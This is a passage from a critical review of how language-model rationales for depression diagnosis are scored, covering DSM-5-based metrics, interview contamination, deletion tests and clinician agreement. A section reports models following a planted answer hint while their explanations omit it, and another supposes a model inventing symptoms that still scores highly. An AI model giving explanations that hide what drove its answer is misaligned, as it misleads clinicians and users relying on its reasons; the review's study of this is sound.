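The Knowledge Attribution Score (KAS) measures whether the claims in that reasoning agree with DSM-5. A language model splits the reasoning into single claims. Each claim gets 2 points if the knowledge graph supports it, 1 if it goes somewhat further than the graph, 0 if the graph has nothing on it and −1 if it contradicts the graph. A program multiplies the points by a match score, which combines embedding similarity with the overlap in clinical terms, and adds up the results:

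s = sum of (points × match score) over all claims

KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The Logic Consistency Score (LCS) measures whether the reasoning follows the diagnostic rule. Yuan and colleagues wrote each disorder's criteria as a function with the required number of symptoms, the core symptoms and the exclusions. A language model applies it step by step to the reasoning, which then gets one of four scores:

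- 0 if it contradicts the DSM-5 rule
- 1 if the logic is partly right but the conclusion is wrong
- 2 if the logic is partly right and the conclusion is right
- 3 if both are fully right

The Diagnosis Confidence Score (DCS) combines the two, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

DCS = λ × KAS + (1 − λ) × (LCS ÷ 3)

In the paper's worked case, a rationale bases a diagnosis of major depression on four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. This breaks the rule twice, so the LCS is 0. The KAS is 0.582, and the paper gives a DCS of 0.291, which is 0.5 × 0.582 + 0.5 × 0. This calculation weights the two scores equally, but Yuan and colleagues state that they set λ to 0.75, which would give a DCS of 0.437. The main results may also use equal weights, since none of their averages reaches the 0.846 that the paper reports for λ = 0.75.

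With either weight, the rule check lowers the score for an error that a symptom-by-symptom comparison would miss. None of the scores for rationales about posts included such a check. The rule check still doesn't cover all of the DSM-5 criteria for depression, because the description of the functions mentions neither the two-week period nor impairment.

### More accurate diagnoses, by GPT-4o-mini's standard

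Yuan and colleagues tested EGDR on D4, a set of 1,339 consultation dialogues in which experts had labeled symptoms, severity and suicide risk. D4 has no DSM-5 diagnoses, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced them from the experts' symptom labels. Accuracy in the table below therefore means agreement with GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses. The direct and step-by-step prompts also contained the DSM-5 criteria, but with less structure.

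| Model | Accuracy: direct / step-by-step / EGDR | DCS: direct / step-by-step / EGDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.59 / 0.73 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.31 / 0.46 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.67 |
| MedLlama 8B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.58 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.21 / 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.31 / 0.56 |

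EGDR gave the highest DCS for all five models and the highest accuracy for four. But the DCS is a poor guide to which model to trust. With EGDR, Gemini and MedLlama both had a DCS of 0.77, yet Gemini was right 88% of the time and MedLlama 68%. Switching MedLlama from step-by-step prompting to EGDR raised its DCS by 0.19 and lowered its accuracy by 0.01.

A second test used MDDial, a dataset with established diagnoses. EGDR raised Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.75 and Claude's from 0.57 to 0.69. But the diagnoses are physical conditions such as asthma and pneumonia, so the test supports the general method but not its use for depression.

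### What a high score leaves open

The KAS is usually close to its maximum. In the paper's comparison of different weights, its mean was 0.94, while the LCS averaged 57% of its maximum. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the LCS is brittle and penalises valid reasoning that departs from the expected structure. Another possible explanation is that the KAS formula adds up the claims instead of averaging them, so a rationale with more claims can score higher. Five supported claims with a match score of 0.8 give s = 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8 and a KAS of 0.9997. Adding a claim that contradicts DSM-5, with the same match score, lowers the KAS only to 0.9993. An empty rationale would score 0.5, not much less than the 0.582 in the worked case.

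The KAS compares a rationale's claims with DSM-5, and the LCS checks its written reasoning, but neither compares the rationale with the patient's words. Suppose a patient tells the clinician that they sleep well, eat normally and enjoy their work. A model could invent five symptoms, including depressed mood, and apply the rule to them perfectly. With the match scores above, its DCS would be almost exactly 1. A high DCS is evidence that the rationale matches the criteria and applies the rule correctly, but not that the patient's words support it.

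Other systems link each judgement to the transcript. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes one that scores the eight items of the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts, and attaches numbered interview passages to each score. In one example, it gives depressed mood a 3, the same as the participant's own score. The evidence is that the participant "hit rock bottom", has been diagnosed with depression and doubts that the medication helps. A reader can look up both passages and confirm that they concern mood. But a 3 on the PHQ-8 means "nearly every day", and the passages don't fully justify that score because neither, as quoted, includes how often the participant felt depressed.

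### Three assessors and 100 samples

*MLlm-DR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had people grade rationales drawn from interviews. Its model, built on the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, uses the transcript and features of the participant's voice and face. It gives each questionnaire item a score from 0 to 3 and a rationale, then adds up the scores. GPT-4o wrote the training rationales after receiving the participant's real score for each item, so it was justifying a known answer, as ChatGPT had done for MentaLLaMA.

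Three physician-trained assessors with backgrounds related to mental health reviewed random test samples, apparently 100 from each of two datasets: CMDC (Chinese interviews with PHQ-9 scores) and E-DAIC-WOZ (English interviews with PHQ-8 scores). They gave a rationale 3 if they would have made the same assessment, 2 if it took a different perspective but reached a similar conclusion, and 1 if they found it unacceptable. The majority decided each score.

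| | CMDC | E-DAIC-WOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales rated "fully agree" | 77% | 64% |
| Rated "reasonable" | 14% | 19% |
| Rated "disagree" | 9% | 17% |
| Agreement between the model's scores and the assessors' | 87% | 73% |
| Assessors' error against the questionnaire (RMSE / MAE) | 3.25 / 2.21 | 5.01 / 3.94 |
| Model's error against the questionnaire (RMSE / MAE) | 3.10 / 2.61 | 4.59 / 3.41 |

MAE is the average error in points, and RMSE gives large errors more weight. The model appears to come closer than the assessors to the participants' own scores on E-DAIC-WOZ, but its figures come from the best of five training runs. Its average errors across all five runs were 4.83 (RMSE) and 3.57 (MAE) on E-DAIC-WOZ, still slightly lower than the assessors', and 3.52 (RMSE) and 2.89 (MAE) on CMDC, higher than the assessors'.

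The ratings mix the quality of the reasons with the quality of the score. A rationale can explicitly be rated "reasonable" if it reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning, and the assessors did not separately check whether the participant had said what the rationale attributed to them. Zhang and colleagues report no measure of agreement among the three assessors. The paper's percentages are consistent with a CMDC test set of 18 people with nine items each. If so, many of the 100 rationales concern the same people.

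The assessors rejected almost twice as many rationales on E-DAIC-WOZ as on CMDC. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's weaker results on E-DAIC-WOZ to the design of the interviews. The 12 CMDC questions follow the PHQ-9, so the model reads only the answers relevant to the item it is scoring, about a minute of talk on average. The E-DAIC-WOZ questions are open-ended, and the model has to search a whole interview of about 20 minutes for every item. The datasets also differ in language and questionnaire, so interview design may not explain the whole gap.

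### When the questions name the symptoms

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Language AI Models of Depression are Criterion-Contaminated*, tested the effect of the questions by interviewing the same people in two ways. Criterion contamination occurs when the outcome a model has to predict depends partly on the model's input. If an interviewer asks "Have you had trouble sleeping almost every night?" and the participant says yes, that answer determines the symptom label. A model that reads the transcript and reports a sleep problem has repeated the answer. Li, Hussain and colleagues call this a "mirror" evaluation.

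The researchers recruited 110 people at a university. Each participant had a life-history interview about school, relationships, health and the future, then a structured interview with ten yes-or-no questions. Nine questions covered the DSM-5 symptoms and one covered distress or impairment. The answers to the structured interview were the labels for both tests. Three models read each transcript separately. For each question, the models answered yes or no for the past two weeks, explained why, and quoted the participant.

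| Model | Precision: structured → life history | Recall: structured → life history | R²: structured → life history | Correlation with PHQ-9: structured → life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 → 0.37 | 0.88 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.27 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 → 0.33 | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.77 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.49 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.66 → 0.35 | 0.92 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.51 |

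R² is the share of the variation in participants' symptom counts that a model's counts explain. About two-thirds of the symptoms that the models reported from the life-history interviews were ones the participant had not confirmed. Participants had an average of only 1.83 of the ten symptoms, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4 Turbo.

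The last column compares the models' symptom counts with the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately, and here the structured interview loses its advantage. Li, Hussain and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the mirror results. That is fair as a conclusion about predicting depression, but it doesn't mean that the models misread the structured interviews. The structured interview's own symptom count correlated at only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so even a model that read every answer perfectly could not have scored higher than that.

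Judged against the PHQ-9, GPT-4 Turbo estimated overall severity about as well from the life-history interviews as from the structured ones, but it got most of the individual symptoms wrong in the life-history interviews. A model can therefore be roughly right that someone is struggling and still give the wrong reasons.

### The ten criteria in the life-history interviews

Li, Hussain and colleagues report how often the interviewer had asked about each criterion directly and how confident the model was on a scale from 1 to 9, but they don't report precision and recall for each one.

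| Criterion | Asked directly | Average confidence | Typical question behind the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 8.9% | 8.53 | What the participant does for fun, how school is going |
| Loss of interest | 2.8% | 8.86 | What the participant does for fun |
| Appetite or weight | 97.1% | 8.14 | Appetite |
| Sleep | 97.1% | 7.66 | Hours of sleep |
| Psychomotor change | 5.3% | 8.63 | Sleep quality, exercise |
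| Fatigue | 0% | 8.03 | Sleep quality |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 3.4% | 8.31 | School, biggest challenges |
| Concentration | 2.3% | 7.20 | Stress or problems at school |
| Death and suicide | 3.6% | 8.68 | Life changes, past treatment |
| Distress or impairment | 12.0% | 7.10 | Areas of difficulty |

The model reported higher confidence about suicidal thoughts, which the interviewer hardly ever raised, than about sleep, which nearly always came up. The prompt may explain this, because it required a "no" with the maximum confidence of 9 whenever the participant had not mentioned a symptom. That is a simpler explanation than the study's, which is that models can pick up on context. A student who doesn't mention suicide in a conversation about school may have suicidal thoughts but not want to bring them up.

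*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) takes a safer approach in its benchmark, Safe-Psych, where a model can get credit for asking a question or declining to answer when a case lacks the information needed for a diagnosis. Psychiatrists decide beforehand which cases lack it and record what is missing.

The life-history interviews were also not entirely free of contamination, because they included direct questions about sleep and appetite. Li, Hussain and colleagues checked this by leaving out one criterion at a time, and the correlations never changed much. Sleep and appetite therefore don't explain the models' success with overall severity.

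### Past distress and other false evidence

GPT-4 quoted 249 utterances from the life-history interviews as evidence of symptoms that the participant had confirmed, and 331 (57%) as evidence of symptoms that the participant had not confirmed. Many of these quotations were about a history of problems, change or getting better. The model apparently mistook past distress for current symptoms, even though the prompt had limited the evidence to the past two weeks.

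Some of the false evidence is unrelated to the participant's symptoms. One participant said "We've noticed a history of mental illness in my family", which concerns other people, and another said they "just needed tutoring and more help". A less clear case is a participant who eats a lot on some days and only drinks coffee on others. GPT-4 labeled this a change in appetite, but the person may always have eaten this way.

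A second reading of the interview may correct these errors. *EDA* (2026) uses a separate review step to check who had the symptom, whether it is current or past, and whether something else explains it. This step may cite only the participant's own statements. Li, Hussain and colleagues also improved results by changing GPT-4's least confident "yes" answers to "no", which raised R² for the life-history interviews from 0.27 to 0.35.

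Some of the 331 quotations may be good evidence. Several students described disrupted sleep in the first interview but denied a sleep problem when the interviewer asked about it directly. A rationale citing their earlier words would be grounded in the interview, even though it counts as a false alarm. One participant did the reverse, describing healthy eating habits in the first interview and then confirming a change in appetite in the second. GPT-4 missed the symptom, but its explanation was a fair account of what it had read.

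### What this implies for posts

Posts resemble the life-history interviews more than the structured ones, because nobody asks the writer of a post about each symptom in turn. High scores on structured interviews are therefore weak evidence that a model can find symptoms in posts. The precision of 0.37 doesn't directly apply to posts either, because people in a depression forum often volunteer their symptoms, whereas the students were mostly talking about other things, and because all three models are now old.

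Studies of posts have a milder form of the same problem. In ReDSM5 and BDI-Sen, the symptom labels come from people who read the same text as the model. These labels are the right standard for checking whether a rationale is grounded in the text, but they can't show whether the writer has the symptom. That would require an independent measure, such as an interview with the writer.

### Separate reasons for symptoms and for the case

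A rationale for a diagnosis needs criterion-level reasons, which connect the patient's words to a symptom, and case-level reasons, which explain why the symptoms together do or don't amount to a disorder. It helps to grade the two kinds separately, as the case of the interviewed band player shows. All five criterion-level reasons were sound, but the case-level reason was not.

*Self-Evolving Human-Centered Framework for Explainable Depression Symptom Annotation* (Cao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a method for creating datasets. A language model selects possible evidence from a person's texts, assesses it against each DSM-5-TR criterion, and combines the results into diagnosis and severity labels for the case. An expert checks and corrects the output. The system stores the evidence, the reasoning and every edit, so a later reader can tell whether an error came from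 a misread sentence or a misapplied rule.

Graders would also need a standard for the case-level reasons, and they could use the rubric in *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated hospital for testing models on psychiatric cases. The rubric caps a diagnostic argument at 2 out of 5 if most of its key judgements lack evidence from the case or support from the criteria, and at 3 if it dismisses other disorders in a single sentence. Clinical terms and length alone don't earn the top score.

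Cao and colleagues report that their framework made annotations more consistent and reduced manual revision in a pilot study. Its most distinctive feature is two memories that store examples and expert feedback, meant to improve later annotations without retraining. They leave testing this feature over several rounds of feedback to future work. Such a test would need to measure whether the reasons become more accurate as well as whether experts change less, because experts who have come to trust fluent drafts will also make fewer corrections.

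## Testing whether the stated reasons led to the decision

A psychiatrist can confirm that a post describes poor sleep and that poor sleep is a DSM-5 symptom, but not that the sentence about sleep led the model to flag the post. Exact quotation doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) describes a suicide risk detector that can only copy its evidence from the post, but the copied phrase may not have caused the risk label, because the model reads the whole post when it sets the label. The "faithfulness analysis" in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) also doesn't show what led to the model's estimates, because three graduate students rated only whether the patient's words supported 359 claims and whether the inferences were correct.

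To test whether the stated reasons led to the decision, researchers have to change the post or the reasons and run the model again. They can delete the evidence that the rationale cites from the post. If the model writes its reasons before its answer, they can also edit the reasons and see whether the answer changes to match. Many of the systems that label posts, including Song and colleagues' student models and the ReDSM5 checker, write the rationale after the label, so editing it can't affect the label and researchers have to change the post instead.

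### Deleting the sentence about sleep

Suppose a model flags the band player's post as depressed and explains that the writer is awake until four on most nights. The obvious test is to delete the sentence about being awake. "Lying there", which opens the next sentence, also hints at a sleepless night, so it has to go too. This leaves:

> I keep going back to two years ago, when my sister was suicidal. She's doing well now. Thursday was band practice and it's still the best part of my week, so I haven't lost interest in everything.

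If the flag disappears, the deleted words probably contributed to it. If the flag stays, the rationale may be false, but there are other possible explanations. The table shows what five hypothetical models would do.

| What makes the model flag the post | Sleep deleted | Sister's suicidal thoughts deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poor sleep | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Only the word "suicidal" | Flag | No flag | No flag |
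| Either one is enough | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Both are necessary | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Neither (it flags almost any post) | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Three of the five models keep the flag when only the sleep evidence is deleted. One of them responds only to "suicidal", so its rationale is unfaithful. Another flags the post if either piece of evidence is present, so poor sleep was a real but not a necessary reason, and the rationale is incomplete rather than false. The third would have flagged the post whatever it contained. Telling these three apart requires the other two deletions, and a longer post with more possible evidence would require many more.

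*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that deletion tests are unreliable for language models, partly because a model may ignore the input and answer from its training. It also acknowledges that, in that case, an unchanged answer can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, since the words it cited made no difference. Deletion can also make an unfaithful explanation look faithful, since the model may change its answer only because the post reads oddly with words missing.

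As a control, the researcher can delete an equal amount of text that the rationale does not cite and compare the effects. *TRIAGE* (2026) shows that written reasons can pass such a test, using a system that predicts patients' risk from medical measurements. For 1,000 patients, erasing random measurements barely changed the predictions, while erasing the cited ones changed them more as the share of erased evidence grew. When the system wrote new rationales, it mostly left out the sentences whose evidence had been erased. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses a similar control, dividing the effect of deleting the cited passages of a clinical trial protocol by the effect of deleting random ones. A ratio of 1 means that the cited passages mattered no more than the random ones.

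The researcher also needs to run the unchanged post several times, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Chen had two large models reason about each post and then rate its severity. When the identical test was repeated, the models changed 105 and 132 of 706 labels (15% and 19%). A single flag that disappears after a deletion is therefore weak evidence. A probability, if the model gives one, is more informative than the flag, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 would show an effect even if the flag stayed in place.

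### Three closed models and 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. These models are closed, so outsiders can change the input and read the output but cannot inspect the computation. The three tests of faithfulness used the same 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The questions are about medicine in general, not depression.

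In the deletion test, the model answered each question and gave up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one quotation removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
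| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that spoiled a right answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |

The paper's main text gives Claude's loss of accuracy as 1 point, but its appendix gives the 8 points shown here. The appendix is probably right, because the last two rows imply a loss of about 7.5 points.

Removing a step harmed ChatGPT's answers more often than it improved them, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude the opposite. The percentages in the last two rows are shares of very different totals, because ChatGPT was right on 92 questions and wrong on only 8. Five percent of 92 is 4.6 and 31% of 8 is 2.5, so harm was more common, which is why accuracy fell. Afolabi and colleagues also take their conclusion as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, but this inference is doubtful. If removing a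 quotation corrects a mistake, the quotation had probably contributed to the mistake, and a rationale that cited it was faithful on that point.

The share of removals that changed the answer is more informative. It is low, at around one in ten, but the questions often contain several clues to the same answer. In the paper's example, a baby has recurrent infections, light skin and silver hair. The first removal deletes "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays with bacterial infections. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasons. They also don't report a control that removes uncited text, so some of the changes may be random variation.

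*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports a related test on 30 MedQA questions. The test measures how much changing a concept in a question affects the model's answer, then compares this with how much the model's explanations imply the concept mattered. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness, with a wide margin of error (0.18 to 0.77). The stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower. Clinical test results tended to affect the answers strongly, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

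### Answers that followed a hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added influences that a faithful explanation would have to mention. In one test, they put three solved examples before each question, and the right answer to all three was option B. The models still chose B only 1% or 2% of the time when another answer was right. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but it had little effect on the models' choices. However, the examples may have pushed Gemini slightly away from B, since it scored 80% when the right answer was B and 97% when it wasn't.

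Hints had a much larger effect. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. With correct hints, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%, and none of the explanations mentioned the hint. The table shows the results with wrong hints.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
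| Chose the option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation acknowledged the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

This is the study's most convincing evidence of unfaithfulness, because only the hint changed and most of the answers changed with it, yet ChatGPT and Gemini left the hint out of their explanations. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgments, but probably too few to change the conclusion. Claude followed the hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so mentioning it didn't make the error less likely.

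### What the physicians and lay readers rated

In the last part of the study, the three models each answered 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' fields included general practice and radiology, and the paper lists no psychiatrist among them.

| Mean rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
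|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
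| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The laypeople trusted all three models about equally, although the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy. The laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians considered them more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). Their trust in ChatGPT's answers was unrelated to accuracy (0.03), and they tended to find its more accurate answers harder to understand (−0.37).

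The physicians' ratings measure the quality of the models' advice, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as assessments of faithfulness. The physicians saw only the question and the finished answer, and the prompt had asked for concise advice, not for reasons. All three models scored about 4 for logical consistency, even though two of them had never acknowledged a hint in the other test.

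### What may carry over to depression

The hint result is the most likely to apply to posts, because prompts for depression detection can contain similar cues. A researcher could add "posted in r/depression" to the band player's post, or a note that a moderator had already flagged it, and check whether the label changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. The "one in ten" figure is less likely to apply. Exam questions contain many clues, and the models' training data may have included some of the questions. A short post may contain only one piece of evidence, so deleting it could change the label much more often.

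Research on other tasks has produced some positive results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict what it will do in related cases. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small models, misled every predictor in the study.

### PIFU's distance between importance scores

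*PIFU* (Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang, 2025) proposes a test designed for depression and anxiety posts. A language model with about seven billion parameters writes an explanation of a post. A much smaller classifier, such as MentalBERT, then makes the decision using the post, the explanation and some similar examples.

The test uses importance scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the classifier's output. The researcher calculates them twice, with and without the explanation, and measures the distance between the two sets:

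D = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the importance of word i with and without the explanation. The explanation counts as faithful if D is at or below a threshold T, and unfaithful otherwise. Priyadarshana and colleagues intend to set T from data and give no value for it. They report no results, only a plan in which 12 clinicians would also rate 200 explanations.

Suppose that, without an explanation, the classifier gives "awake" an importance of 0.5, "suicidal" 0.4 and "interest" 0.1. With an explanation that cites poor sleep, the scores become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The distance is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.28. If T were 0.2, the explanation would count as unfaithful, even though it cites poor sleep and "awake" was the most important word both times. If the explanation had been "The writer feels worthless" and had not changed the scores, the distance would be 0 and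 this invented reason would count as faithful.

A changed pattern isn't good evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The explanation is part of the input, so it isn't clear whether it is supposed to explain the decision made without it or the decision made with it. If it explains the first, a changed pattern shows only that the extra text affected the classifier, not that the text misdescribed the original reasons. If it explains the second, we would hope to find an effect, because the stated reasons then helped to produce the label.

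Priyadarshana and colleagues assume that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different prediction from the model's own. But their formula compares words' importance scores instead of predictions, and these scores can change a lot while the label stays the same. The formula also adds up the differences over all the words, so a single threshold could be stricter for long posts than for short ones. A more direct test would check whether the words that the explanation cites have the highest importance scores when the explanation is absent. This would at least compare the stated reasons with an estimate of the actual ones, even if the explanation came from a separate explainer.

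### Symptom directions inside Gemma 3

Researchers can examine an open model's computation directly. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for depressive symptoms in Gemma 3 27B's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. They used the version that had not been further trained as a chatbot.

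1. They took 51 descriptions of symptoms from six clinical sources, including DSM-5 and the PHQ-9. Two psychiatrists sorted them into three groups: 19 for mood and thinking, 24 for bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, and 8 for suicidality.
2. Claude Opus 4 rewrote every description in the third person, so that differences in format would not separate the groups.
3. Gemma processed each description, and the researchers recorded its activations at 63 points in the network. Several measures of distance agreed that the three groups were furthest apart at layer 21.
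4. They averaged the activations for each group at that layer. Each average is a "symptom vector", a direction in a space with 5,376 dimensions.
5. They scored new passages by how far their activations pointed along each vector, with a correction because the three vectors are nearly parallel.

The new passages came from William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible*, a handbook on depression, and ReDSM5. There were 141 passages for each group. The table shows their median scores.

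| Passages about | Mood score | Bodily score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood and thinking | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the matching group has the highest score, which Zhu and colleagues take as agreement with the clinicians. In each row, however, the highest score is for suicidality. The scores can rank passages on one kind of symptom, but a passage's highest score does not reliably show which symptom it describes. All the mood passages came from the two books, while 106 of the 141 suicidality passages came from Reddit, so some of the separation between groups may reflect the type of text, despite the rewriting.

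Zhu and colleagues only read the activations and did not test whether altering these directions changes the model's output. Their results are evidence that Gemma's activations contain information about symptoms, but not that Gemma would use this information to decide whether a post shows depression. Gemma didn't label any posts or write any rationales in the study, so the results can't show whether a model's stated reasons led to its decision.

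One could test this by removing a direction while the model processes a post and checking whether the flag changes. If removing a sleep direction made no difference, a rationale that cited poor sleep would be suspect, although, as in a deletion test, other evidence in the post could be enough to keep the flag. The three vectors are too broad for this test, because sleep shares one with appetite, fatigue and psychomotor change. The method itself is feasible. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) describes a tool that can measure and alter features for symptoms of depression and mania, though its purpose is to study such processes in the models themselves, not to check their reasons for labeling a post.

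### The missing test on depression data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deleted the sentence cited in a rationale about depression and reported whether the label changed, though several come close.

*DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that assesses depression risk from video blogs, using speech, sound and images. Removing explicit depression-related words from the text lowered its accuracy from 92.4% to 90.2%, and removing the whole sentences containing them lowered it to 86.9%. The words came from a general category rather than the system's own rationales, so the test measures how far the system relies on explicit language, not whether its stated reasons led to its decisions. *MATCHA* (2026) reports similar tests on Chinese posts about several disorders. Hiding the names of disorders caused most of the loss in performance, and hiding other clinical terms as well made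 little further difference.

*Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a program that varies a person's details until a classifier changes its prediction. In one example, the prediction changed from depression to no depression after the program altered the person's age group and four symptom answers, including trouble sleeping. This method explains the classifier's decision directly, but it doesn't test reasons that a language model wrote.

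Another study shows why accuracy can't replace such a test. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used several language models to judge whether interviews contained enough evidence for each symptom label. Depending on the model and the prompt, 69% to 97% of three models' correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence in the interview. For example, a model can correctly report no sleep problem when nobody mentioned sleep. Xu and colleagues do not infer how the models reached these answers, which would require changing the interview and asking the models again.

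Chen's study of Reddit posts has the most direct evidence on whether a model's listed symptoms account for its label. In one condition, each model gave a status and a brief reason for every PHQ-9 symptom, then rated the post's severity. Chen also applied a rule to the same answers that labeled a post "severe" if five or more symptoms were marked as present. Of the 50 posts labeled severe in one dataset, the models' own ratings missed between 13 and 19, while the rule missed between 37 and 44. The models must have rated many posts as severe without marking five symptoms as present. They may have given extra weight to one alarming symptom or to the intensity of the language, or used something they left out of these answers.

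Because the model lists symptoms before it gives a rating, researchers could change "sleep: present" to "sleep: absent" in the list, have the model continue from there, and see whether the rating falls. The post would still contain the evidence of poor sleep, so an unchanged rating could mean that the model used the post instead of its own list. Deleting the sentence about sleep from the post as well would help to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the post.

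## How far clinicians agree and how explanations affect them

Almost every score for a rationale depends on expert judgment, sometimes from only one expert, and a second expert might have graded quite differently. One exception is the test of deleting a sentence from a post and running the model again, which takes no clinical judgment. The scores also don't measure how a rationale affects its readers, who may accept a wrong label because the reasons sound right.

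### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Psychiatrists can disagree considerably even when given the same instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot replies. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They practiced with the scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each reply.

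The table shows five of the factors. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Mean score: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
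| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

A single psychiatrist's scores had poor reliability by this standard on all eight factors. The factor closest to what someone grading a rationale would check is correctness, meaning whether a reply fits clinical evidence. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, averaging the scores of about twelve psychiatrists would raise its ICC from 0.204 to 0.75.

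The psychiatrists disagreed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD. That is discouraging for depression, where few things matter more than how a grader judges a possible suicidal thought.

### How an ICC works

Graders can have a low ICC without holding opposite opinions. For example, one psychiatrist might grade each of four rationales exactly one point lower than another does.

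| | Psychiatrist 1 | Psychiatrist 2 | Variance between rationales | Variance between graders | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales of mixed quality | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.50) = 0.77 |
| Mostly good rationales | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 0.33 |

In both rows, the two psychiatrists rank the rationales in the same order, and their scores always differ by one point. The ICC still drops from "excellent" to "poor" because the scores in the second row vary less from one rationale to the next. In real ratings, the gap between raters also varies across rationales, which adds a third term to the denominator and lowers the ICC further.

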